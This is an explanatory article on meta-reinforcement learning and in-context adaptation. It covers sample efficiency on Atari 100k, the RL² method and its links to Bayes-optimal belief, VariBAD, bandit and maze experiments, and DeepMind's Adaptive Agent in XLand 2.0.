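# Meta-reinforcement learning and in-context adaptation as routes to sample-efficient agents

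## Why do reinforcement-learning agents need so much experience?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make decisions by acting and receiving numerical rewards for the results. It has produced agents that master Go and StarCraft II, steer stratospheric balloons and control the plasma in a fusion reactor. Most needed an enormous amount of practice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, played 21 million games in training. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that a professional playing five games a day would need about 11,500 years to play that many.

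Sample efficiency is how little interaction with a task an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) tries to improve it by training the agent on many tasks in advance, so that it learns how to learn new tasks quickly. In some of these systems, the agent then improves on a new task using only what it holds in memory, without changing its neural network's weights, which is called in-context adaptation. How much experience this could save depends on how an ordinary agent uses its experience.

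### How an agent learns

At each step, an agent receives a description of the current situation (the state), picks an action, and gets back a reward and the next state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. An attempt, which most papers call an episode, is one pass through the task from reset to end, and the return is the total reward over an attempt. The return usually weights a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

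*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses a racing game as an example. The state is the picture of the track, perhaps with the car's speed. The actions are steering, accelerating and braking. The reward is 1 for crossing the finish line and 0 for everything else. Because the discount factor γ is below 1, a quick finish is worth more than a slow one.

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy comes from a neural network, and the agent learns by changing the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. DQN, the DeepMind agent that learned to play Atari video games from screen images in the 2010s, is a typical example. Its network estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. After a step that brings reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm compares its estimate with r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward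 received plus the discounted value of the best next action. It then adjusts the weights slightly to bring the two numbers closer together. The adjustments have to be small because the same weights produce the estimates for every state, so a change large enough to fully correct one estimate would make many others less accurate.

### Where the experience goes

The racing agent gets no reward until it crosses the finish line, so before its first finish it has no basis for preferring one action to another. This is the problem of sparse rewards. Suppose a task gives a reward only at the end, and reaching the end takes ten correct actions in a row, with four to choose from each time. An agent choosing at random would succeed about once in a million attempts. If each correct action were rewarded immediately, and the agent remembered which actions were correct, it would need about forty tries.

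Many agents explore in a way that is close to random choice. Under the standard "ε-greedy" rule, the agent takes a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. The rule does not steer the agent toward places it has not yet visited.

An agent that has found the reward once still can't tell which of its hundreds of actions mattered, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem. The update described above passes value back one step at a time, so the last action before the finish gains value first, the action before that gains value on a later update, and so on. Discounting adds another difficulty. With γ at 0.97, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 5% of its full value, and with γ at 0.997 it counts for about 74%. A low γ makes the agent nearly ignore distant rewards, while a high γ makes it estimate total reward over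 a long and uncertain future.

The agent also starts with no knowledge of the world. A newly initialised network has to learn from rewards even what a person already knows when first playing a racing game, such as what a road is and that it's best to avoid walls.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, attribute the need for so much experience mostly to this lack of prior knowledge. They note that the best Atari agents of the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of continuous play to master one game, while the human player in the same experiments needed 2 hours. This comparison became a standard motivation for meta-RL. It is a little unfair, since the person also had a lifetime of experience seeing and handling things, but that difference is central to their argument. If prior knowledge explains the gap, an agent should have a way to acquire it too.

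### Two hours of Atari

Since 2020, researchers have tested sample efficiency on Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. The emulator repeats each action for four frames, so the agent gets 111 minutes of play per game. Scores are scaled so that a random player gets 0 and the human tester gets 1. A few easy games produce huge scores, which distort the mean more than the median or the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of all runs).

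EfficientZero, developed by Ye and colleagues, was the first agent to beat the human average within this budget, with a mean score of 1.94 and a median of 1.09. DQN had reached 2.20 and 0.96 with 500 times as much data. EfficientZero trains a network to predict what follows from each action, then uses it to search through possible futures before each move. Reward alone provides too little information to train such a network, since it is one number per step and often zero. EfficientZero therefore also compares its prediction of the next situation with what actually followed, a comparison of at least a few hundred numbers per step.

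An agent can be sample-efficient without a learned model of the game. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, got an interquartile mean above 1 with BBF, a descendant of DQN that neither plans nor trains on simulated experience. BBF updates its weights eight times per step, compared with once every four steps for DQN, and uses a much larger network. Reusing data this much normally makes a network overfit its early experience, so BBF periodically resets part of its weights toward random values. It also trains its network to predict its own future internal states, much as EfficientZero does, and removing that objective hurt performance substantially.

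Progress since then has been slower than the number of new methods suggests. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, raised the mean to 2.43 and the median to 1.29, and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named their agent as the state of the art a year later. In January, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observations to Events*, presented EASimulus as the first agent with a learned model to pass the human level on the interquartile mean. This claim holds only because their comparison excludes agents that search; Schwarzer and colleagues had already credited EfficientZero with passing that level. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, slightly outperformed BBF in August, but their comparison also left out the EfficientZero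 agents.

| Agent | Source | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Games above human (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero (2021) | Ye and colleagues | 1.94 | 1.09 | at least 1.0 | 14 |
| BBF (2023) | Schwarzer and colleagues | 2.25 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 12 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | Wang and colleagues | 2.43 | 1.29 | – | 15 |
| EASimulus (January 2026) | Peng and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 12 |
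| Stabilised Q-learning (August 2026) | Chen and colleagues | 1.80 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 14 |

The last column is the telling one. EfficientZero beat the human tester in 14 of the 26 games in 2021, and the best count in the table is 15. More computation still buys something: Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five BBF networks together and raised the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.96, at about eight times the computing cost. (Both figures come from a cheaper setting with two updates per step.)

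The failures look like what sparse rewards would produce. In Freeway, where the player scores by getting a chicken across a busy road, EfficientZero V2 scored 0.0, the same as random play, against 29.6 for the human, though BBF scored 25.5. In Private Eye, the human scored 69,571 and EfficientZero V2 about 100. Both games are among the 26 that Feigenbaum and colleagues describe as not requiring advanced exploration or memory. Schwarzer and colleagues found the 29 other games in the full collection significantly harder.

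So a good part of those 40 days came from using data inefficiently, and better algorithms have removed it without any prior knowledge from other games. But each of these agents still learns every game from scratch, so spending two hours on Pong doesn't shorten the two hours it needs for Breakout.

### What designers do about the cost

Two hours of Atari experience is easy to collect in an emulator, but experience on a physical robot is much harder to collect. Suppose a robot arm must put one block on top of another. A reward of 1 for a standing stack and 0 otherwise describes the goal exactly, but an arm that moves at random will practically never earn it. Wang and colleagues cite a controller that learned from camera images to turn objects of complex shapes in a robot hand. It needed nearly 100 million interactions. At ten actions a second, that would take almost four months of continuous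 movement, not counting the time needed to pick up dropped objects.

Designers therefore tend to change the task. They might shorten the attempt, so that the arm starts with the block in its grip and has ten seconds to place it. Credit for success is then divided among only a few actions, but the robot never learns to fetch a block. They might add intermediate rewards for touching, gripping and lifting, though holding a block in the air may then earn more reward than stacking it. They might shrink the state space by supplying the blocks' coordinates instead of camera images, which requires equipment to measure them. Or they might move the whole task into a simulator, where attempts cost almost nothing but the friction between two blocks is only approximate.

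Researchers also use these practices outside robotics. Duan and colleagues tested their method on a maze task with a reward of 1 for reaching the target, a penalty of 0.04 per time step to encourage speed, and a penalty of 0.001 for hitting a wall. They also kept the training mazes small.

Simplifying a task makes learning feasible, but the agent then learns the simplified version. The simulator is probably the simplification the field relies on most. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) argues that the prominent successes of reinforcement learning come largely from domains with highly accurate simulators, and that the resulting agents typically fail to transfer to settings even slightly different from the ones they trained in. For many everyday jobs, a good simulator may not exist. Wang and colleagues give housework as a case where building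 one could be hard.

### Training on many tasks first

Meta-RL tries to avoid starting every task from nothing by having the agent do its slow learning once, across many tasks, so that it comes to each new one prepared. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot cook. Every kitchen has its own layout, and pots and spices are hidden in cupboards. Training from scratch in a customer's kitchen would take too long and could be dangerous, since the robot's early behaviour is random. A robot that has practised in many different kitchens can learn something more general, such as how to search a kitchen and remember where things are.

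The task distribution is the collection of training tasks and how often each kind comes up. In most research, the tasks have the same kinds of states and actions but differ in their rewards or in how the world responds. Hoppmann and Scholz turn their racing game into a task distribution by varying how slippery the track is.

Training then runs as two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop is the fast learning within one task. The agent gets a lifetime, a series of attempts at the same task during which it keeps its memory, and it tries to do better as the lifetime goes on. The outer loop is slow. It draws a task from the distribution, lets the inner loop run for a lifetime, measures the return, adjusts the weights so that future lifetimes will go better, and draws another task. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the return of one attempt at one task. Here the quantity to maximise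 is

J(θ) = the average, over tasks drawn from the distribution, of G(K) + G(K+1) + … + G(H),

where θ stands for whatever the outer loop adjusts, G(i) is the return of attempt i, and H is the last attempt of the lifetime. K is the first attempt that counts. With K at the very start, every mistake costs something from the first step. A later K gives the agent some free attempts, and Beck and colleagues note that this leads it to learn riskier ways of exploring.

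In some methods, the inner loop changes the weights through a few ordinary learning steps from a well-chosen starting point. In RL², the weights stay fixed during a lifetime, and the network learns by updating its memory.

According to Beck and colleagues, meta-reinforcement learning reduces the data an agent needs to learn a new task, but the training beforehand takes significantly more data, and the agent may cope badly with tasks unlike those it trained on. The design effort that used to go into writing learning algorithms also shifts to building training environments.

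To find out whether an agent has learned to learn, researchers test it on held-out tasks, which are excluded from training. An agent can appear successful on these tasks because of its zero-shot performance, which is how well it does on its first attempt, before any practice. It can also appear successful because it improves over repeated attempts. An agent that scores 80 on both its first and tenth attempts has general skills but shows no sign of learning, while one that climbs from 10 to 80 has adapted.

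A toy case from Biedenkapp shows that prior training can't always replace experience with the task at hand. A hidden switch determines which of two actions earns a reward. If both positions are equally likely, no amount of training gives an agent better than a 50% chance of choosing correctly on its first try. An agent that remembers the result can choose correctly on every later try.

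## How does RL² produce a network that learns without changing its weights?

To adapt, an agent facing Biedenkapp's hidden switch needs a memory of which action it tried and whether a reward followed, and a rule that turns this memory into its next choice. In RL², the method Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, a recurrent neural network supplies both. Hoppmann and Scholz count RL² as the first landmark of memory-based meta-learning, the line of work that led to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. The name is short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning". The slow learning is the outer loop, and the fast learning is the inner loop, which runs entirely inside the trained network.

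### One lifetime, step by step

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time. Its memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state, which had 256 numbers in Duan and colleagues' experiments. At each step, the network combines the new input with the hidden state from the previous step to produce an output and an updated hidden state.

Training goes as follows:

1. The training program draws a task from the task distribution and sets the hidden state to a fixed starting value.
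2. At each step, the network receives the current observation, its own previous action, the reward that followed, and a termination flag, which is 1 if the attempt has just ended and 0 otherwise.
3. The network updates its hidden state and outputs a probability for each action. The program draws an action from these probabilities and carries it out, which produces a new observation and reward.
4. When an attempt ends, the task goes back to its start, but the hidden state carries over into the next attempt.
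5. After a set number of attempts, the lifetime is over. The program resets the hidden state and draws another task.
6. After a batch of lifetimes, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward per lifetime.

Steps 1 to 5 contain the inner loop, and step 6 is the outer loop. For step 6, Duan and colleagues used Trust Region Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. It maximises the objective J(θ) given earlier, with every attempt counted, including the first. The only change to J(θ) is that discounting runs through the whole lifetime instead of restarting with each attempt.

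After training, step 6 is skipped and the weights stay fixed. The network stores what it learns about a new task in the hidden state, which the next reset erases. The weights are like a computer program's code and the hidden state is like its variables. A program that keeps score in a tennis match updates its variables after each point without rewriting its code. Because the hidden state changes at every step, the agent can also change its behaviour during an attempt. Beck and colleagues contrast this with MAML, a method that adapts the weights and has to finish whole attempts before it can update them.

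DQN uses rewards only to adjust its network's weights. RL² also uses them this way in its outer loop, but it feeds each reward to the network as input when it arrives. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) removed the reward from the network's inputs and left everything else in place. Their agents then did no better than chance on simple choice tasks.

Wang and colleagues (a DeepMind group, not the one behind EfficientZero V2) developed essentially the same method in parallel. They cite Duan and colleagues' paper as closely related work that appeared while they were finishing their own. The two groups differed mostly in their choice of tasks. Duan and colleagues mainly used randomly generated tasks that had little structure in common, while Wang and colleagues looked for tasks with strong shared patterns that a network could learn to exploit.

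Papers in this literature use "episode" and "trial" inconsistently. Duan and colleagues call one pass through a task an episode and the whole series of passes a trial. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), the paper on the Adaptive Agent, reverses the terms, so an episode contains several trials and the memory resets only between episodes. Wang and colleagues also call the whole series an episode. A result "after five episodes" can therefore refer to five passes or five whole series.

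### A two-armed bandit

The simplest tasks in both papers are bandits, named after slot machines. The agent repeatedly chooses among several "arms", each of which pays out with a fixed probability unknown to the agent, and tries to collect as much reward as possible in a limited number of pulls.

The easiest bandit in Wang and colleagues' experiments has two arms and a lifetime of 100 pulls. In half of the tasks, arm A pays 1 with probability 0.9 and arm B pays 1 with probability 0.1. In the other half it is the reverse. An ideal learner who knew this would start with a belief of 0.5 that A is the good arm. Suppose it pulls A and wins. Bayes' rule then gives

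P(A is good, given one success on A) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

A second success on A raises the belief to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. A failure on A after the first success would bring it back to 0.5.

Because the arms are opposites, a failure on B and a success on A are equally strong evidence that A is good. The learner can therefore summarise its history in one number, d, which goes up by one with each result that favours A and down by one with each result that favours B. The probability that A is good, given this history, is 9^d / (9^d + 1), and the best policy is to pull A when d is positive, B when it is negative, and either when it is zero.

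This policy earns an average of 0.5 from the first pull, 0.82 from the second and third, and 0.88 from the fourth. The highest possible average per pull is 0.9. Over 100 pulls, the policy collects about 89.4 on average, compared with 90 for someone who knew the good arm from the start.

The slow outer loop can find this policy without anyone programming d or Bayes' rule into the network. At the start of training, the network picks arms roughly at random and collects about 50 per lifetime. Learning to prefer A doesn't help, because always pulling A collects 90 in half of the tasks and 10 in the other half, which still averages 50. The network can raise the average only by making its next choice depend on earlier results. In some lifetimes it happens to repeat an arm that has just given a reward, and it tends to collect more in those lifetimes, so the outer loop shifts the weights to make such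 repetition more likely. To do this well, the network has to carry something equivalent to d in its hidden state.

### Acting on a belief

A bandit is difficult because the agent can't observe which task it is in. The task's identity can be treated as a hidden part of the state that stays the same for a whole lifetime, an approach Duan and colleagues trace back to control theory in 1960. A series of attempts at an unknown task then becomes a single long attempt at a problem the agent can only partly observe. The best policy for such a problem has to depend on the agent's history, or on a summary that keeps everything relevant in it, such as the belief.

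Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, set out the standard mathematical version, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. It replaces the state s with a pair (s, b), where b is the belief, the probability of each possible task given everything the agent has seen so far. After each action, the environment moves to a new s, and b changes by Bayes' rule:

new probability of a task ∝ old probability of the task × probability of the latest observation and reward under that task.

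The reward for an action is the average reward under the current belief. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it maximises expected return in this enlarged problem.

The construction explains why RL² agents explore. An action that yields no immediate reward but provides information leads to a pair (s, b) with a sharper belief, from which the agent can expect more reward later. The action's value includes this later reward, so the agent needs no separate curiosity bonus. A Bayes-optimal agent explores only as much as increases its expected return over its remaining lifetime, so it explores less as the end approaches.

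In the two-armed bandit above, every pull is equally informative, so the agent never has to give up reward to learn. Wang and colleagues built an 11-armed bandit where learning quickly does require giving up reward. One of the first ten arms, the good arm, pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh arm pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the good arm, so a payout of 0.2 means that arm 2 pays 5. A lifetime lasts five pulls. On the first pull, the eleventh arm pays 0.55 on average and each of the others pays 1.4, so an agent that maximized only the next reward would never pull the eleventh. But an agent that pulls it once and then pulls the good arm four times collects 20.55 on average, while an agent that tries the first ten arms in turn until it finds the good arm collects only 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and the good arm from then on.

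An agent explores more efficiently when it plans with its whole belief than when it acts on a single guess drawn from it. Zintgraf and colleagues hide a goal in one cell of a 5 × 5 grid. The agent loses 0.1 for each step spent elsewhere and gains 1 for each step on the goal. Each attempt lasts 15 steps, after which the agent returns to its starting corner. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells along an efficient path. A common shortcut, posterior sampling (also called Thompson sampling), draws one possible goal at random from the belief, walks straight to it, and draws another if the goal isn't there. This is much easier to compute, but the agent keeps crossing cells it has already ruled out. From its second attempt onward, the Bayes-optimal agent matched an agent that knew where the goal was, while posterior sampling needed six attempts.

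Zintgraf and colleagues, though, call computing a Bayes-optimal policy exactly "hopelessly intractable for most interesting problems". The designer would have to list every possible task with its probability, update the belief over all of them at each step, and plan for every way the belief might change.

### Why training leads toward Bayes' rule

RL² skips all of these calculations and needs only a supply of sample tasks. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why it can still end up near the Bayes-optimal policy. In training on the two-armed bandit, A is the good arm in 90% of the lifetimes that begin with a success on A, because good arms succeed nine times as often as bad ones. The network has received identical inputs in all of these lifetimes, so it can't treat them differently. To earn the most on average, it has to act as if A has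 a 90% chance of being good, which is the probability that Bayes' rule gives.

The same holds for any history and any task distribution. Among training lifetimes that share a history, each possible task appears as often as Bayes' rule predicts. Sampling tasks therefore produces data that already reflect the Bayesian calculation, and the network only has to fit them. Ortega and colleagues describe this as turning probabilistic inference into curve fitting. The computation needed for inference moves into training, so the trained network produces its answer in one quick pass.

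Ortega and colleagues give the example of a small network trained to predict the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The ideal predictor only has to count heads and tosses. After h heads in n tosses, it gives the next toss a probability of (h + 1) / (n + 2) of landing heads. The order doesn't matter, so heads-tails and tails-heads lead to the same state, and a diagram of the possible states forms a regular lattice. When they plotted the trained network's hidden states in two dimensions, they got nearly the same lattice.

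The argument depends on some large assumptions. The network must be able to represent the optimal strategy, with a hidden state big enough to hold the necessary summary, and training must find that strategy. Ortega and colleagues call the assumption about training "a very strong assumption". The number of situations the network must tell apart also depends on the task distribution. With coins, many histories reduce to the same two counts. When histories don't reduce in this way, the number of situations grows exponentially with the length of the lifetime.

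*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all simple enough to solve exactly. Each lifetime lasted 20 steps. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal agents, and training runs that started from different random weights converged on the same behaviour.

The researchers also compared what the trained and optimal agents kept in memory. They trained a small extra network to translate one agent's memory into the other's, then checked whether the translated memory led to the same predictions or choices. Translating from the trained agent to the optimal agent worked very well. Translating the other way was less accurate, probably because the trained agent stores details that the optimal agent discards. For instance, it may have different hidden states for heads-tails-heads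 and tails-heads-heads, which differ only in order.

Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the memories of untrained networks often translated about as well. A large recurrent network with random weights already stores most of its input history in some form. The match in behaviour is more convincing, but it comes from tasks chosen because the optimum is easy to compute. Mikulik and colleagues say that in harder tasks, the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may fail to reach it.

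### Making the belief explicit

In RL², any belief is buried in the hidden state, and the network learns to form it only because doing so eventually brings more reward. VariBAD, the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, trains the belief directly. It has three parts:

- An encoder, which is a recurrent network like the one in RL², reads the history and outputs a belief about the task. This belief is a probability distribution over a short list of numbers m that stands for the task (five numbers in the grid example), given as a mean and a variance for each.
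- A decoder takes m and predicts the states and rewards of the whole lifetime, including those still to come.
- The policy receives the current state together with the belief, much as in the Bayes-adaptive account.

At each step t, the encoder and decoder learn to maximise

(how well the decoder predicts the lifetime from m) − (how far the belief has moved from step t − 1 to step t)

The first term is the expected log-probability of the states and rewards that occur. It can include future states and rewards because training uses recordings of complete lifetimes. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. It keeps the belief from shifting more than the new evidence justifies. After training, the decoder is no longer needed, and the encoder and policy adapt to new tasks with fixed weights, as in RL².

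Zintgraf and colleagues note that without the decoder and its objective, their method essentially reduces to RL². The decoder provides a richer training signal, much as EfficientZero does by comparing predicted and actual situations. The encoder can learn from every state and reward, even in a lifetime when the agent never reaches the goal. They found that the encoder could usually learn from prediction alone, without any signal from the policy's rewards.

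An explicit belief also lets researchers inspect what the agent has inferred. In the grid, the decoder's predictions showed where the agent expected to find the goal. The predicted chance of reward fell to zero for each cell the agent visited, and the variance of the belief dropped close to zero once the agent found the goal. VariBAD matched the fully informed agent from the third attempt, one attempt later than the Bayes-optimal policy.

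Four further tasks used simulated walking robots. In one, a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah has to run either forward or backward and must learn from its rewards which direction is correct. VariBAD and RL² were the only methods tested that adapted within the first attempt, and VariBAD performed nearly as well as a policy that was told the task. RL² earned less reward than VariBAD on the HalfCheetah direction task, and its training was slower and less stable. A method related to posterior sampling began to do well only from the third attempt.

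More recent work supports the value of prediction. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) compared agents with and without modules that predict future observations, on several partly observable tasks with known optimal solutions. The agents with these modules formed internal states closer to the Bayes-optimal beliefs than conventional meta-RL agents did. Training on reward alone can in principle lead a network to the right belief, but it seems rather inefficient.

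### How well RL² learned

Duan and colleagues first tested RL² on bandits in which each arm's payout probability was drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They compared it with algorithms designed for this problem. UCB1 adds a bonus to the estimated value of arms it has rarely tried. The Gittins index gives each arm a score that includes the value of learning more about it, and always choosing the arm with the highest score is Bayes-optimal if the pulls go on forever and later rewards are discounted. The table shows the average total reward in five of their nine settings.

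| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 10 | 500 | 249.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 10 arms and 100 pulls, RL² slightly beat the Gittins index, 83.5 to 82.8. The Gittins index assumes an endless series of pulls, and Duan and colleagues had to approximate it, so a method trained for exactly 100 pulls could do slightly better without beating the true optimum. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² did clearly worse than the Gittins index, 438.9 to 463.7, but still achieved 88% of the index's advantage over random choice.

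Wang and colleagues got a similar result on bandits with two independent arms and 100 pulls. Their network beat Thompson sampling and UCB but did slightly worse than the Gittins index.

### What held the outer loop back

The shortfall with 50 arms and 500 pulls has two possible explanations. The network may have been unable to carry out a better strategy, for example because its hidden state was too small to track 50 arms. Or better weights may have existed, and the outer loop failed to find them.

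To find out which it was, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy recorded choices of the Gittins index on bandit problems. The trained network did as well as the Gittins index on new bandits. It could therefore represent the better strategy, which satisfies one of Ortega and colleagues' assumptions, but the reinforcement learning in the outer loop hadn't found that strategy, which violates another.

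Imitation is easier because the network gets the right answer for every pull. The outer loop of RL² gets only the rewards, so it must assign credit among up to 500 choices across a whole lifetime, instead of within a single attempt. The discount factor may have made this harder. Duan and colleagues trained with γ at 0.99, which reduces a reward 500 pulls away to less than 1% of its value, so the training probably gave too little weight to early exploration in the longest lifetimes.

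Results on random tabular tasks were similar. Each task had 10 states and 5 actions, with randomly drawn rewards and transition probabilities, and each attempt lasted 10 steps. RL² beat all the hand-designed algorithms when a lifetime had 10, 25 or 50 attempts. With 10 attempts, it collected a total reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed algorithm. With longer lifetimes, the best hand-designed algorithm did better, collecting 1,973.9 over 100 attempts compared with 1,913.7 for RL².

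RL²'s advantage in short lifetimes makes sense. Ten attempts give the agent 100 steps to learn about 50 combinations of state and action, too few to form a good estimate of the whole task. Duan and colleagues think the other algorithms explore for too long in this situation. RL² trains for a lifetime of a particular length, so it can learn to settle early for something good enough.

### Mazes and pictures

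The hardest test in Duan and colleagues' paper was a maze that the agent saw only through first-person images. The maze and the target's position stayed the same throughout each lifetime, so a good agent would explore on the first attempt and go straight to the target on the second. Training used 1,000 different small mazes, with two attempts of up to 250 steps in each, and testing used 1,000 new ones.

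In the new small mazes, the average length of a successful path fell from 52.4 steps on the first attempt to 39.1 on the second, a drop of about 25%. The agent found the target more than 99% of the time on both attempts, so the improvement was in speed. In 91.7% of the mazes, the second path was no longer than the first.

The gains were weaker in larger mazes, which the agent had never trained on. Paths shortened from 180.1 steps to 151.8 (about 16%), and only 71.4% of second paths were as short as the first or shorter. In the small mazes, the average path got longer again after the second attempt, rising to 42.6 steps on the third and 43.9 on the fifth. The agent had trained on lifetimes of two attempts, and it had apparently learned to use one attempt's worth of experience rather than to keep improving. Even in small mazes, it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again.

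The results also depended heavily on the starting weights, and all of these figures come from the best training run. Meta-training lets the finished agent avoid the problem of sparse rewards, but the outer loop still has to overcome it during training.

Wang and colleagues gave a clearer example of learning from a single experience, based on an experiment with monkeys that the psychologist Harry Harlow published in 1949. Harlow repeatedly offered a monkey two objects, with food always under the same one, and replaced both objects after a number of choices. After practising with many pairs, the monkeys chose correctly from the second choice onwards with each new pair, whether their first choice was right or wrong.

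In Wang and colleagues' version, the agent chose between two photographs on a simulated screen by turning its view toward one. One photograph earned a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 1 for the whole lifetime, and the two swapped sides at random. With photographs not used in training, the best agents chose correctly from the second choice onward, as Harlow's monkeys did. But the outer loop was unreliable here too. With the best settings the researchers found, 43% of training runs reached this level with a two-layer recurrent network and 26% with a single layer.

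Stoican, Cangelosi and colleagues (2026) report in *Task-Specific Exploration in Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Task Reconstruction* that existing meta-RL methods often struggle to explore new tasks effectively. They also found that adapting was harder than researchers had assumed even when the agent had full information about the task, so an agent that knows which task it faces may still be unable to perform it.

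## How does DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learn a new 3D task in minutes?

In January 2023, DeepMind presented the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. AdA is much larger than RL² but adapts in the same way, through its memory and with fixed weights. It solves tasks in a simulated 3D world whose rules it often has to discover by experiment.

| | RL² in the mazes (2016) | AdA, single-player version (2023) |
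|---|---|---|
| Memory | Recurrent network with a hidden state of 256 numbers | Transformer-XL with a range of about 1,800 steps |
| Outer-loop algorithm | Trust Region Policy Optimization | Muesli |
| Training tasks | 1,000 mazes | A pool of 25 billion generated tasks |
| Attempts per lifetime in training | 2 | 1 to 6 |
| Length of an attempt | Up to 250 steps | 75 to 300 steps |

### A world with hidden rules

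AdA trains in XLand 2.0, an extension of an earlier DeepMind simulator. The player moves around a landscape with plateaus and drops, and can pick up, carry and push objects in four shapes and three colours. AdA receives a first-person colour image of 72 × 96 pixels.

Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube or bringing two particular objects within a metre of each other. AdA receives the goal in coded form, so it doesn't have to work out what the goal is. It earns reward on every frame in which the goal is met and on no others. The reward is therefore sparse, but an agent that reaches the goal sooner earns more before time runs out.

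The agent needs to experiment because of what DeepMind calls production rules. Each rule has a condition and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in it vanish and the new ones appear. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube that come near each other might turn into a purple cube and a black cube. A task may show the player its rules in full, or it may hide a whole rule, one of the objects involved, or the relation that triggers the rule, such as touching or being near.

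The task generator picks a goal at random, then works backwards to add a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger in sequence to get the objects the goal requires. It also adds up to 10 irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules, which can use up a necessary object and produce only useless ones. An agent that triggers every rule it can find will often make the task unsolvable for the rest of the attempt.

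An attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, depending on the task. The world then returns to its starting state, except that the player may face a different direction.

### One task from experiment to refinement

DeepMind's researchers hand-wrote a test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, in which the agent must hold a black cube but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. The landscape has one-way drops and restricted views, so a wrong turn can also ruin an attempt.

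AdA begins by bringing different objects together. Sometimes it finds the combination that makes the cube, and sometimes it loses the ingredients. The next reset restores the objects but doesn't erase AdA's memory of what happened. Once AdA has found the solution, it uses later attempts to collect the right objects more efficiently. When given eight attempts, AdA earned almost as much reward on the last one as a copy whose weights DeepMind had trained further on the hand-written tasks.

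The researchers call this "hypothesis-driven exploration". Their evidence is AdA's scores and the paths it took. Mikulik and colleagues had decoded agents' beliefs from their memory in bandit tasks and compared them with the ideal ones. The AdA researchers did not do this, and nobody could compute the ideal belief in a world as complicated as AdA's.

### How much AdA improves

DeepMind tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator. Neither their landscapes nor their combinations of goal and rules had appeared in training. Because these tasks can look arbitrary to a person, the researchers also wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand, designed to require a wide range of behaviour.

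The possible reward varies from task to task, so the researchers scored AdA by dividing its reward on the last attempt of a lifetime by the best last-attempt reward of a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks. A score of 1 means that AdA learned about as much in a few attempts, using only its memory, as it would from further training of its weights. AdA can score 1 and still do poorly on a hard task, because the fine-tuned copy can also do poorly on it.

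AdA's scores rose with more attempts on over 80% of the 1,000 tasks. The gain was particularly large between one attempt and two, but scores kept rising up to 13 attempts, more than twice as many as AdA ever had in training. With only one attempt, AdA scored as well as an agent trained only on single attempts. Learning to adapt had therefore not reduced its zero-shot performance, and its improvement wasn't due to an unusually weak start.

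A less impressive result is that AdA's first-attempt scores were the same whether it had one attempt or eight, even though it receives the number of remaining attempts as an input and could use the first of eight to gather information. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, it may be best in XLand not to sacrifice reward on the first attempt, or the training may have discouraged doing so. AdA learned from the rewards of every attempt, which corresponds to setting K at the start in the objective J(θ), and discounting reduced the value of later attempts.

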